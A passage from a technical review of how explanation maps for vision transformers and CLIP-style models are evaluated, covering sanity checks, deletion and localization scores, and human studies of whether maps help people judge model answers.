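To test whether a map depends on the class or text prompt, the researcher changes only that and keeps the model and image fixed. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, for example, the map for "dog" should be brighter on the dog and the map for "cat" brighter on the cat. The researcher can correlate the two maps or check whether the brightest point moves. If the maps are nearly identical, they cannot explain why the model gave one answer and not the other. However, this test only works if the evidence for each word is in a different part of the image. Nearly identical maps for "dog" and "collie" would not be a failure, because the same animal is evidence for both.

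Plain attention rollout always fails this test because its formula does not include the class, so the correlation between the two maps is exactly 1 for every photograph. Rollout would probably pass a weight test, though, because randomizing the query and key matrices would replace the learned attention pattern with an unrelated or almost uniform one.

Attention maps from CLIP's image encoder also fail the prompt test because the encoder never receives the text. In multimodal language models, the words of a question can influence the attention map, but in the *AnswerMap* experiments the map's centre barely moved when the object in the question changed.

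Even a map with a separate formula for each class may not separate the classes well. Ntrougkas and colleagues tested T-TAME on a photograph of two dogs, an Ibizan hound and a collie. For the vision transformer, the maps for both breeds highlighted both dogs and differed only in intensity. For convolutional networks, the maps separated the dogs. Ntrougkas and colleagues suggest that transformers use the whole scene, and that a second dog may count as evidence for the first. Another possible explanation is that T-TAME is less sensitive to the class on this model. Covering one dog and measuring the score for the other breed would help to decide between these explanations.

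*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) is about detecting answers that a model gives without relevant visual evidence. In an appendix, the researchers describe a pilot experiment with a large CLIP-style encoder and nine prompts. They paired each prompt with a matching image, an unrelated image and a blank one, and made Grad-CAM maps whose gradients depended on the text. When the prompt was about a rocket launch and the image was a chest X-ray, the map highlighted edges in the X-ray. When the prompt was about lung opacity and the image showed a cat, the map highlighted fur. They concluded that attention in such an encoder follows visually prominent regions whether or not they match the prompt.

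The pilot had only 27 image-text pairs, and an unrelated prompt is an odd test because there is no correct place to highlight. The pilot does show that a bright region is not evidence that the object named in the prompt is present. A prompt for a second object in the same image would test more directly whether the map highlights what the prompt names.

Miah and colleagues also tried to use the maps to tell matching pairs from those with blank or unrelated images. Grad-CAM had an AUROC of 0.543, barely better than chance, while attention rollout reached 0.750. Rollout did not reliably distinguish unrelated images from matching ones, and its higher score doesn't require any sensitivity to the text. A measure that separated all the blank images from the matching ones but did no better than chance on the unrelated ones would also score 0.75, the average of 1 on half the comparisons and 0.5 on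 the other half.

Patch vectors showed a mismatch between image and question more clearly. The researchers compared each patch's vector with the question and averaged the ten highest similarities in each layer. In the late layers, this average rose to about 0.20 for matching images but stayed between 0.12 and 0.14 for unrelated ones. Rescaling each image's similarity map to fill the same colour range hides this difference.

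The signal was weak when the unrelated image came from the same field. Miah and colleagues combined the patch similarities and the overall image-text similarity into one score. On three medical image datasets, the score's AUROC for telling the right image from another of the same kind was only 0.497 to 0.626, compared with at least 0.816 on the other seven datasets.

These experiments changed the image instead of the prompt, and they measured the strength of the match, not its location. Li and colleagues came closer to testing the prompt in 2023. They found that CLIP's uncorrected similarity map for a real label closely resembled its map for an empty string, which is strong evidence against the uncorrected map. None of these experiments measured how far a CLIP map moves when the prompt changes from one visible object to another.

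The amount of attention to an image can also depend on the question without showing whether the question fits the image. Miah and colleagues measured relative attention per image token in Gemma3-4B, a multimodal language model, using 80 examples of each condition. Attention was highest with no question (0.277), lower with the right question (0.223) and lowest with an unrelated one (0.153).

### Stability under small changes

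For some changes, a map should stay almost the same. A stability test adds faint noise or brightens the image slightly, confirms that the model's answer is almost unchanged, and measures

‖M(x′) − M(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

Here x is the original image, x′ the altered one and M the map. The ratio is high when a tiny change to the image changes the map a lot. A doctor could then get two different explanations for two almost identical scans of the same patient.

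A low ratio means little by itself. A map that always shows a bright circle in the centre scores 0, because it depends on neither the image nor the model. An edge detector would also score low. Stability therefore counts in a method's favour only if its maps also change when they should.

The patch grid complicates the test for vision transformers. Moving a photograph eight pixels to the right can push a dog's ear across the border between two patches, which changes the content of both, although a person would hardly notice. If the patches are 16 pixels wide, moving the photograph 16 pixels shifts the content of every patch by one column, so the researcher has to shift the map back before comparing it with the original. Some difference will remain because the tokens have new position embeddings.

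An unstable map may also accurately reflect an unstable model. The model can keep answering "dog" while switching from relying on the ear to relying on the tail, and a faithful map should then change. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017). They added a constant to every pixel and adjusted the first layer of a second network to cancel it, so both networks computed the same thing. Some methods still gave different maps, and the difference could only come from the explanation method. For integrated gradients, the outcome depended on the baseline.

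Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, showed that someone can alter CLIP's explanation maps while the model's prediction stays the same.

### Criticism of the tests

Using simple tasks of their own, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld found in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that some of the 2018 conclusions could be artifacts of the original tasks. If the images show white digits on a black background, for example, a trained network and a randomized one can both respond only to the digit, since the rest of the picture is empty. Their maps may then look alike even if the method describes each network correctly. A fair test needs images in which the two networks can rely on different regions.

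The choice of similarity measure can reverse a result. When Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3, people could still make out the bird in the maps from integrated gradients. The rank correlation with the original maps also stayed high when computed on absolute values, but it dropped to about zero almost immediately when the signs were included. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the image's difference from a baseline, so the image can remain visible in the map even when the gradients are random. If a pixel differs from the baseline by 0.9 and its neighbour by 0.1, random gradients of 1 and −1 give values of 0.9 and −0.1, and the first pixel is still brighter when the signs are ignored.

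In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace failed sanity checks and disagreements between methods to assumptions that papers often leave unstated, such as the choice of baseline. They recommend reporting these assumptions with the map.

The formula in the scaling study has a different problem, because it takes the absolute value of the correlation. Correlations of −0.8 and 0.8 therefore give the same degradation. If randomization turned a map into its exact negative, with the background bright and the object dark, the degradation would be 0.

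Alexander Binder and colleagues made two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023). The first is that when a researcher randomizes only the upper layers, the lower ones still produce strong activations in some places and weak ones in others. If one channel has an activation of 10 and another of 0.1, random weights of 0.5 and −0.5 turn them into contributions of 5 and −0.05. The strong channel still dominates, and a correct map should reflect that. Vision transformers may preserve even more of this pattern, because their residual connections carry the tokens past a randomized layer.

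Binder and colleagues also object that noise scores very well on weight tests. Two maps of unrelated random values have a correlation near zero, so a method that produced only random maps would get almost the highest possible degradation. They therefore consider these tests unsuitable for ranking methods.

The scaling study gives some reason to take this seriously. GradientSHAP had the highest degradation on both transformers. On the pet photographs, Cedro and Chlebus also selected as many of each map's brightest pixels as there were pixels inside the animal's outline, then measured the share that fell inside it. For GradientSHAP on the Base-size transformer, the share was 34.8%. A random ranking would have scored about 30%, because the animals filled 29.7% of the average picture. The model could have relied on the background, but noisy maps would explain both results.

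### What a pass and a failure establish

If a map passes the weight test, it depends on something the model has learned, which rules out an edge detector or a bright circle in the centre. The test does not show that the map ranks the regions correctly, or which method is right when several pass. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two maps can differ that much even when both depend heavily on the weights.

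A map that depends more on the model's weights isn't necessarily more plausible either. In the scaling study, the degradation of integrated gradients was 0.713 for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and 0.994 for a pretrained one. But across all 60 comparisons of pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch, the pretrained network's maps fitted the human outlines significantly better in only 15, though some comparisons involved a network that had not finished training.

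Failing each test rules out different uses of a method. Rollout fails the class test, so it is unsuitable for explaining why a model answered "dog" and not "cat", but it can still give a rough picture of how attention connects the patches to the class token. Failing the weight test is more serious for a developer who wants to find out what a model has learned. The developer has good reason to reject the method for that purpose if the trained and randomized models produce similar maps under several measures, with the class fixed, on images where the two models should rely on different regions.

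## Deletion and localization scores

Sanity checks can rule out a method, but they can't rank the methods that pass, so researchers mostly use automatic scores to compare them. Deletion and insertion scores are meant to measure faithfulness, based on how strongly the regions a map ranks highest affect the model's output. Localization scores measure how well a map agrees with a box or outline that someone drew around the object, which is a form of plausibility.

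### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes an image's patches one after another, starting with the one that the map ranks highest, and records the model's score after each step. Suppose an image has only three patches and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.90. Two maps rank the patches differently:

| Order | Full image | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
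| Map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

The last column is the area under the curve, calculated as the mean of the averages of neighbouring values. For map A, these averages are 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20, so the area is 0.43. A lower area is better because the probability falls sooner when a map ranks the important patches first.

An insertion test starts with an empty image and reveals the highest-ranked patches first. If map A's order gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.90, the area under the curve is 0.57. A higher area is better in this test. Insertion and deletion tests can disagree. Suppose a model can recognize a tennis scene from either the racket or the ball. A map that ranks the racket first and the ball last does well on insertion because the racket is enough for the model to recognize the scene, but badly on deletion because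 the ball keeps the probability high until the end.

The deletion area also depends on the model. A model that stays confident with half the picture missing has a large deletion area regardless of the map, so comparisons are safest between maps of the same model, with a random deletion order included for reference.

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, removed all 196 patches of each image twice, first from most to least important and then in reverse. They subtracted the area under the first curve from the area under the second, so a random order would score about 0. On ImageNet photographs with a Base-size vision transformer, attention rollout scored 0.269, Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method scored 0.340, and Su and Luo's own method, BiCAM, scored 0.382. On photographs with two object classes, rollout fell to 0.148 while BiCAM rose to 0.463. The gap probably widened because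 rollout gives the same map for both classes.

### What replaces a removed patch

Removing a patch from a photograph means replacing it, often with a black square. A photograph with 50 black squares is unlike the model's training data, so the score may fall because the image looks strange rather than because evidence is missing.

The breast MRI study *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* shows how much this matters. It tested seven mapping methods on a model that uses a vision transformer to sort scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". These are some of the deletion areas for four ways of removing a patch:

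| Map | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method clearly beat a random order. The black was far darker than any value in the test scans. The areas in that column are all close to one third, which could happen in a three-class task if a few black patches were enough to make the model give every scan about the same three probabilities.

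The ROAR benchmark (2019) was one response to this objection. Sara Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from all the images and trained a new model on the altered images, so that gaps were no longer unfamiliar. Several explanation methods did about as well as random rankings. But the maps explain the original model, and the new one may learn to use evidence that the original ignored.

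In 2022, Yao Rong and colleagues avoided retraining with ROAD, which replaces deleted pixels with values estimated from the surrounding ones. The resulting image looks more natural, but the replacement pixels may still contain some of the evidence.

Transformers allow a third solution, attention masking, which prevents the other tokens from attending to the removed patch. The breast MRI study favours this option because it removes the patch completely and introduces no artificial colours. Masking also separated the better methods from a random order most clearly. A model may still respond oddly if it was not trained with missing tokens.

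The same fill can distort some maps' scores more than others, so it can change the maps' ranking as well as the areas themselves. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested models that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. Each image is a small grid in which 0 means background and other values mark working and faulty chips, so setting a pixel to 0 is a natural way to remove a chip.

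With that fill, rollout on a small vision transformer had a deletion area of 0.221, while Grad-CAM on three other networks had areas between 0.440 and 0.544. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead, rollout's area rose to 0.693, and the best score was 0.559, from Grad-CAM on a ResNet. They suggest that blurring a cluster of faulty chips leaves part of it visible, which worsens the score of a map that located the cluster precisely. They therefore treat a deletion score as depending on the model, the map and the fill together.

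### Testing signs and sizes

Deletion curves use only the order of the patches. Two newer tests also use the values on the map.

The faithfulness violation test, which Yibing Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022, checks whether the sign of a feature's score matches the feature's effect on the prediction. Suppose a map gives an animal's collar a positive score for "wolf", but removing the collar raises the probability of "wolf" from 0.60 to 0.70. The collar was evidence against "wolf", so its score should have been negative. The test removes the feature with the strongest score from each input and counts how often such mismatches occur. They occurred with most of the methods that Liu and colleagues tested, and especially often with raw attention. Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot mark a feature as lowering a class's probability.

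BiCAM is a recent attempt to keep both positive and negative values in explanation maps. For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, its map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and its map for "zebra" has the opposite signs. Su and Luo caution that a negative value describes the effect of a very small change in the model's internal vectors, which may differ from the effect of removing the zebra.

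Junyi Wu and colleagues proposed SaCo, the salience-guided faithfulness coefficient, in 2024. It sorts the pixels into groups of equal size by their map values, removes one group at a time and checks whether groups with higher values have larger effects. Each pair of groups counts in proportion to the difference between their map values. For example, suppose three groups have total values of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the model's score by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10:

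| Pair | Difference in map value | Larger value has the larger effect? | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 3 | Yes | +3 |
| First and third | 5 | Yes | +5 |
| Second and third | 2 | No | −2 |

The coefficient is the sum of the contributions divided by the sum of the differences, here 6/10 or 0.6. It ranges from −1 to 1, and a random map scores about 0. Wu and colleagues found that the measures then in use often failed to distinguish advanced methods from random maps. Attention maps scored as more faithful on SaCo when a method added gradients and combined several layers. Computing SaCo still requires replacing the removed pixels, so the choice of fill affects the score too.

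### Why localization rewards plausibility

The pointing game, the simplest localization score, counts how often a map's brightest point falls on the labelled object or inside a box drawn around it. The chance that a random point lands in the box equals the box's share of the image, so it is easier to score well by chance when the box is large.

A stricter version, the energy-based pointing game, measures the share of the map's total value that lies inside the object's exact outline. Even a good map can have a modest score. Suppose an object fills 18% of the picture, and the map has an average value of 0.80 on the object and 0.15 elsewhere. The average is more than five times as high on the object, but the score is only (0.18 × 0.80)/(0.18 × 0.80 + 0.82 × 0.15), or 54%.

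Both versions assume that the model used the object. Suppose a model recognizes cows by the grass around them. Covering the grass lowers the probability of "cow" from 0.90 to 0.20, while covering the cow lowers it only to 0.85. A faithful map is brightest on the grass, so it fails the pointing game, while a map that highlights the cow passes but does badly on a deletion test. A developer who chose a method by its localization score would reject the one that revealed the model's reliance on grass.

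Localization is evidence of faithfulness only if the researcher knows from another source that the model relied on the object. Synthetic datasets are meant to provide that knowledge. In FunnyBirds, for example, researchers can remove the parts of artificial birds one at a time.

Su and Luo's tuning experiments show the two goals diverging on real photographs. BiCAM has a temperature setting that makes the attention weights more even. The results for three settings on PASCAL VOC were:

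| Temperature | Overlap with outlines (IoU) | Faithfulness in patch removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.447 |
| 2 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| 3 | 0.206 | 0.490 |

Overlap more than tripled from the first setting to the second, while faithfulness hardly changed. The researchers chose the second setting, which had the best overlap, although the third was more faithful. Similarly, using the last eight of the 12 layers gave better overlap than using all 12 (0.370 against 0.284) but slightly lower faithfulness (0.463 against 0.475).

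Localization scores can also rank methods differently. On ImageNet, BiCAM had the best IoU, 0.542, compared with 0.203 for the method of Chefer and colleagues. BiCAM also covered 93% of the labelled region, compared with 22% for their method. But 91% of the area their method selected was inside the labelled region, compared with 59% for BiCAM. BiCAM probably covered so much because Su and Luo rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and kept everything above 0.5. If a map originally runs from −1 to 1, this rescaling puts a neutral patch exactly at the threshold.

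*HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) compared real explanation maps with a fixed bright blob in the centre of the picture. The blob does not depend on the image or the model, yet it had the highest IoU and average precision, because the objects in the ImageNet photographs used are large and central.

They also found that maps could locate objects well even when the calculation behind them was wrong. In AttnLRP, the relevance should add up to the model's score. They applied AttnLRP to five networks with operations it has no rules for, and the relevance added up to zero on four and to about three times the score on the fifth. The maps' brightest points were still on the object in 80% to 98% of cases.

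HiLRP adds the missing rules, but its pixel-level maps still summed to only 13% to 77% of the model's score on the same five networks.

### Thirteen methods on eight models

The benchmark that Nishankar and colleagues released in August 2026 applied one protocol to 13 methods, eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Boxes around the objects filled 59% of the picture on average, and a random point hit them 61% of the time. These are some of the results for the original vision transformer design in its Base size:

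| Method | Brightest point in the box | Share of map inside the outline | Change under small alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 | – |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | – | 0.090 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | – | 0.926 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.939 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.176 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.699 |
| Plain gradients | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.692 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM++ gives each location its own weight, whereas Grad-CAM uses a plain average. The last column shows the largest change in the map across three slightly altered copies of the image, so a lower value means a more stable map.

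Rollout was the most stable of the 13 methods but barely better than a random point at finding the object. Its nearly flat maps probably explain both results, since a flat map has little that could change.

Grad-CAM++'s brightest point landed on the object less often than a random point would, yet 44% of its map's total brightness was inside the object's outline, more than for plain gradients or SmoothGrad. The brightest point may often have been in the background while much of the remaining brightness was on the object. Its instability also varied widely between images. In a second run on 100 images, the median change was 2.0, but one image reached 523 and pulled the average up to 18.1. Nishankar and colleagues trace this to a division in the formula whose denominator can come close to zero when every token attends to every other.

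Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the box test on three of the newer transformers. On the same three networks, the share of its map inside the exact outline was only 0.51 to 0.60. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the box test greatly overstates success. But the second score changes both the region, from a box to an outline, and what is measured, from the brightest point to the whole map. A share of 0.54 can come from a map clearly concentrated on the object, as the example with the object filling 18% of the picture shows.

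The methods ranked differently on different networks. The rank correlation between two networks' pointing scores averaged 0.35 over all pairs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.17 between the ResNet and one of the two EfficientViT models. Grad-CAM's pointing score fell from 0.98 on the ResNet to 0.55 on that EfficientViT model, below the score of the random point.

The benchmark provides much less evidence about faithfulness, and it did not include deletion curves. Its main faithfulness test removed random sets of 224 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and correlated the change in the model's output with the map's values for those pixels. The average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085 and did not differ significantly between methods (p = 0.57).

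The small number of random sets explains much of the noise. Nishankar and colleagues used 20 per image instead of the software's default of 100. With 20 sets, chance alone gives a single image's correlation a standard deviation of about 0.23, close to the benchmark's typical spread of 0.234. They limit their conclusion to this configuration, so larger regions or more sets might still show differences between the methods.

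The results also all come from a single random seed, and the networks differ in both design and size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters. Before scoring, the researchers took the absolute value of every map, which counts evidence against a class as evidence for it. No people took part, so the scores do not measure whether a map helps anyone.

The number of images is uncertain too. The HiLRP paper has the same first author and reprints most of the pointing scores, but it says the full comparison used 100 images. With 100 images, the margin of error on rollout's score of 0.64 would be about ±0.09, too wide to distinguish it from the score of a random point.

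### Conflicting results for rollout, Grad-CAM and RISE

Results for Grad-CAM in medical studies from 2025 differ from the benchmark's. In *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, Chung, Won and colleagues (2025) trained Base-size vision transformers on four tasks: finding colon polyps, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus, and bone abnormalities. For each task, they started training from four different sets of weights and had medical experts draw boxes on 50 images.

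Last-layer attention beat Grad-CAM on the pointing game in 14 of the 16 combinations. Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method had the best IoU in 13 of them. In another 2025 study, which used blood cell and breast ultrasound images, Barekatain and Glocker got their most faithful maps from Grad-CAM on a DINO model, but they compared Grad-CAM only with gradient-weighted rollout.

Results from four studies show the extent of the conflict. Each row compares an attention map with Grad-CAM on a vision transformer:

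| Study and images | Score | Attention map | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishankar and colleagues, photographs | Pointing game, higher is better | 0.64 (rollout) | 0.93 |
| Chung and colleagues, breast tumours, DINO weights | Pointing game, higher is better | 0.52 (last layer) | 0.10 |
| Jia and colleagues, wafers | Deletion area, lower is better | 0.211 (rollout) | 0.492 |
| *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, breast MRI | Deletion area, lower is better | 0.413 (rollout) | 0.336 |

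Part of the conflict comes from the size of the boxes. A map can easily hit a box that covers most of a photograph, whereas all the maps of breast tumours had very low IoU. In the oesophagus task, where the boxes were large, the highest pointing score, 0.98, came from last-layer attention in a model trained from scratch. That model classified only 69% of the images correctly, compared with about 85% for the three pretrained models. Chung and colleagues warn that such boxes inflate the scores and recommend exact outlines.

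The treatment of classes explains another part. The breast MRI study averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes to compare Grad-CAM more fairly with attention maps, which are the same for every class. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than last-layer attention (0.407) and rollout (0.413). Much of its lead therefore seems to depend on using class information. The averaged version also used absolute gradients, so the loss of class information may not account for the whole change.

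Jia and colleagues offer a different explanation. They expected a map to be more faithful if it uses the operations that carry information through the model, as rollout uses attention weights, than if it reconstructs importance from gradients. Their wafer results fit this. On the same vision transformer, rollout scored 0.211 and last-layer attention scored 0.367, while Grad-CAM scored 0.492, about the same as a random order.

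RISE did better still, with deletion areas on the wafers between 0.091 and 0.130 for all four networks. It repeatedly hides random parts of an image and credits each pixel according to the model's score when that pixel is visible. It needs no access to the model's internals. RISE has an advantage in this test because it sets hidden pixels to 0, as the deletion test does. It also took 4,000 runs of the model per image, while rollout needed one.

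The order changed again on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of manufactured products with and without defects:

| Network and its method | Deletion area | RISE on the same network |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.413 | 0.886 |
| Swin, Grad-CAM | 0.509 | 0.709 |
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 0.671 | 0.938 |
| Vision transformer, rollout | 0.770 | 0.656 |

Here Grad-CAM beat RISE on three networks, and RISE beat rollout on the fourth, a vision transformer. The last result is fragile because it depends on how fine RISE's mask grid is. When Jia and colleagues used a finer grid, RISE's area on the vision transformer rose from 0.656 to 0.989, well above rollout's 0.770, though they tested only 50 images instead of 200.

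Jia and colleagues suspect that the difference between the datasets comes from pretraining. They trained the wafer models from scratch but started the MVTec models from ImageNet weights, which may leave the attention weights poorly matched to the new task. The deletion test may be another cause. These models decide whether a product is defective, and a blanked-out region can look like a defect. The probability of "defective" would then stay high whatever the test removed. RISE's scores on the DenseNet fit this explanation, with a deletion area of 0.938 and an insertion area of 0.937. RISE would also have trouble producing a useful map, because its masks would have the same effect.

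On MVTec, rollout had the worst deletion area of the four standard methods but the best overlap with the outlined defects, with an IoU of 0.244 compared with 0.102 to 0.141 for Grad-CAM on the other networks. An inspector comparing the maps with the defects would probably have preferred rollout despite its deletion score. The deletion scores come from different networks, and the deletion test may not suit the task.

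"Grad-CAM" can refer to different calculations on a vision transformer. Nishankar and colleagues computed it from the normalization step at the start of the last block, while Chung and colleagues used the last self-attention layer. Scores also vary with the software. On the same vision transformer in the benchmark, Grad-CAM's average change under small alterations was 1.94 with a standard software library and 0.27 with the researchers' own simplified version. A low score for Grad-CAM on a transformer may therefore reflect the layer or the software more than the method.

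## Whether maps help people judge a model's answers

Researchers can compute deletion and localization scores without showing anyone a map. To find out whether a map is useful, they have to compare how well people perform a task with and without it.

### Tasks and controls

In one common task, participants see an image, sometimes with a question, and predict what the model will answer. People can do this fairly well without a map, because an accurate model usually gives the answer they would give themselves. If a classifier labels about 90% of animal photographs correctly, someone who names the animal correctly in each one will predict about 90% of its outputs. A study therefore needs a group without maps and enough images that the model gets wrong. In a variant called counterfactual prediction, participants predict whether the model's answer will change when part of the image is blurred.

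A map can also reveal a model's output without explaining it. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes a hypothetical bird detector whose map highlights the upper half of the image whenever it detects a bird and the lower half whenever it doesn't. Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every output from the map. To avoid this, researchers can show maps only for practice images, then test people on new images without maps.

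Telling right answers from wrong ones is closer to what a doctor has to do. Participants see the model's answer with a map and accept or reject it, while a control group judges the same answers without maps. Model selection is a task for developers, in which participants choose the better of two models. Its control group has to see both models' predictions, because the predictions alone may reveal which model is better.

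Comparing people who see maps with people who don't can't show why the maps helped. A colourful heatmap may make people look more carefully or take the model more seriously, whatever it highlights. To separate this effect from that of the map's content, researchers can show another group random maps, such as maps from other images. If these help just as much, the content of the real maps made no difference.

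Recognition and preference tasks don't require people to decide whether a model is right. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants tried to name an object from a heatmap and a masked version of the photograph. They then saw the whole photograph with its label and picked the one or two clearest and most accurate maps. Their choices measure plausibility, as do the rankings of CLIP maps for artworks in *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History*.

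Researchers also have to be careful about what they reward participants for. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes an experiment in which lay people each judged 15 classifications of skin lesions, shown with explanations. The researchers varied how they introduced the model's limitations and how well the model performed on the cases each participant saw. They paid a bonus for accurate estimates of the predictions' quality, so participants gained nothing by expressing more or less trust than they had.

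### More trust without better decisions

An invented example shows why it isn't enough to measure trust. A model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and people accept or reject each one:

| | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 15 | 22 |
| All answers accepted | 75 | 88 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 74 |

A decision is correct if the person accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Without maps, people accepted 60 right answers and rejected 15 wrong ones, for 75 correct decisions. With maps, they accepted 66 and rejected 8, for 74. The total number of answers they accepted, right or wrong, rose from 75 to 88, so they would probably report more trust on a questionnaire even though their decisions got slightly worse.

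The share of correct decisions also depends on how often the model is right. If people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table, the maps would lower that share from 68% to 60% for a model that is right half the time. For a model that is right 95% of the time, they would raise it from 84% to 91%, simply because people would accept more answers and nearly all of them would be right.

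The gap between the two acceptance rates is a more stable measure because it doesn't depend on what share of the model's answers are right. Without maps, people accept 86% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, a gap of 36 percentage points. With maps, they accept 94% and 73%, a gap of 21 points, so they are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Attention maps for visual question answering

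*Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (Ray, Cogswell and colleagues, 2021) tested attention maps on a model that answers questions about photographs. A convolutional network, ResNet-152, turned each photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of features. Four transformer layers then combined these with features of detected objects and the words of the question. The map showed the last layer's attention to the grid, averaged over all heads and tokens.

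One group of participants saw a photograph, a question and the map, and predicted whether the model would answer correctly. A separate group made the same predictions without a map. Both groups earned a bonus for accuracy. Their predictions were correct 57.18% of the time without maps and 56.87% with them, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The participants tended to expect a right answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the image. Ray and colleagues measured this relevance as the rank correlation between the attention map and a record of where people had looked to answer the same question. Average relevance was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong, so it was almost useless for predicting correctness. In one example, the model was asked what kind of truck a photograph showed. The map highlighted the truck, but the model called a dump truck a "pickup".

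As a remedy, Ray and colleagues added error maps. They trained a second network to predict whether the model would fail, then used Grad-CAM to highlight the regions that contributed to a prediction of failure. If both the attention map and the error map are bright on the truck, the model probably attended to the right region but may misinterpret what is there. They also tried replacing the attention map. One group saw the map from the single attention head that best distinguished right from wrong answers on other data, and another saw a map trained to imitate where people look.

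| Participants saw | Accuracy | Right answers they expected to be right | Wrong answers they expected to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 57.2% | 64.0% | 50.7% |
| Last-layer attention | 56.9% | 63.2% | 50.4% |
| Selected head and error map | 60.0% | 59.5% | 39.6% |
| Human-like attention and error map | 60.1% | 65.2% | 44.9% |

The error maps widened the gap from about 13 to 20 points, mainly because participants expected fewer of the wrong answers to be right. The paper's summary gives an expected improvement of 30%, but measured accuracy rose by only about three percentage points. With 2,250 to 3,960 ratings per group, the margin of error on that difference would be more than two points even if the ratings were independent, which they weren't, because five people rated each case. Both groups also saw a new attention map, so the study can't show how much the error map alone contributed.

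The network that produced the error maps predicted the model's failures with about 70% accuracy, while the people who saw its maps reached 60%. They might have done better if Ray and colleagues had simply shown them the network's prediction.

### HIVE and the acceptance of wrong answers

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) is a much broader test, made up of 19 studies with 50 online participants each. It compared four methods, all on convolutional networks. Grad-CAM produces heatmaps, as does BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image with example patches from training photographs.

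In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was correct. Kim and colleagues left out the names of the classes so that participants had to rely on the explanation instead of their own knowledge. These were the results for photographs of birds:

| Method | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|
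| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

With Grad-CAM, participants accepted right predictions only 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was wider on ImageNet photographs, where they accepted 70.8% of the right predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes.

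But the study cannot show that the explanations caused this acceptance, because it had no group without them. Kim and colleagues considered such a group pointless, since people who see neither a class name nor an explanation have nothing to judge, so they compared the results with chance. They could have shown random maps to a group to measure how many predictions people accept when the map contains no information.

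The main test, the distinction task, avoids part of this problem because participants can't accept every explanation. They saw four candidate classes, each with its own explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM on birds, they picked the correct species in 71.2% of cases when the model was right, but in only 26.4% when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25%.

Kim and colleagues also asked which species the model had chosen. When the model was wrong, 53.6% of replies correctly named its choice. Participants could therefore often tell which species the model favoured but not that it was wrong, which is a reasonable outcome for a faithful map.

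The participants still valued explanations, even though these had not reliably helped them find mistakes. They would have switched to a model without explanations only if it was, on average, 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

Kim and colleagues list their small participant groups and the study's differences from real use as limitations. The participants knew little about machine learning and spent about seven minutes on average on a Grad-CAM study. Bird experts might have used the same maps differently.

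### Choosing a model and predicting its behaviour

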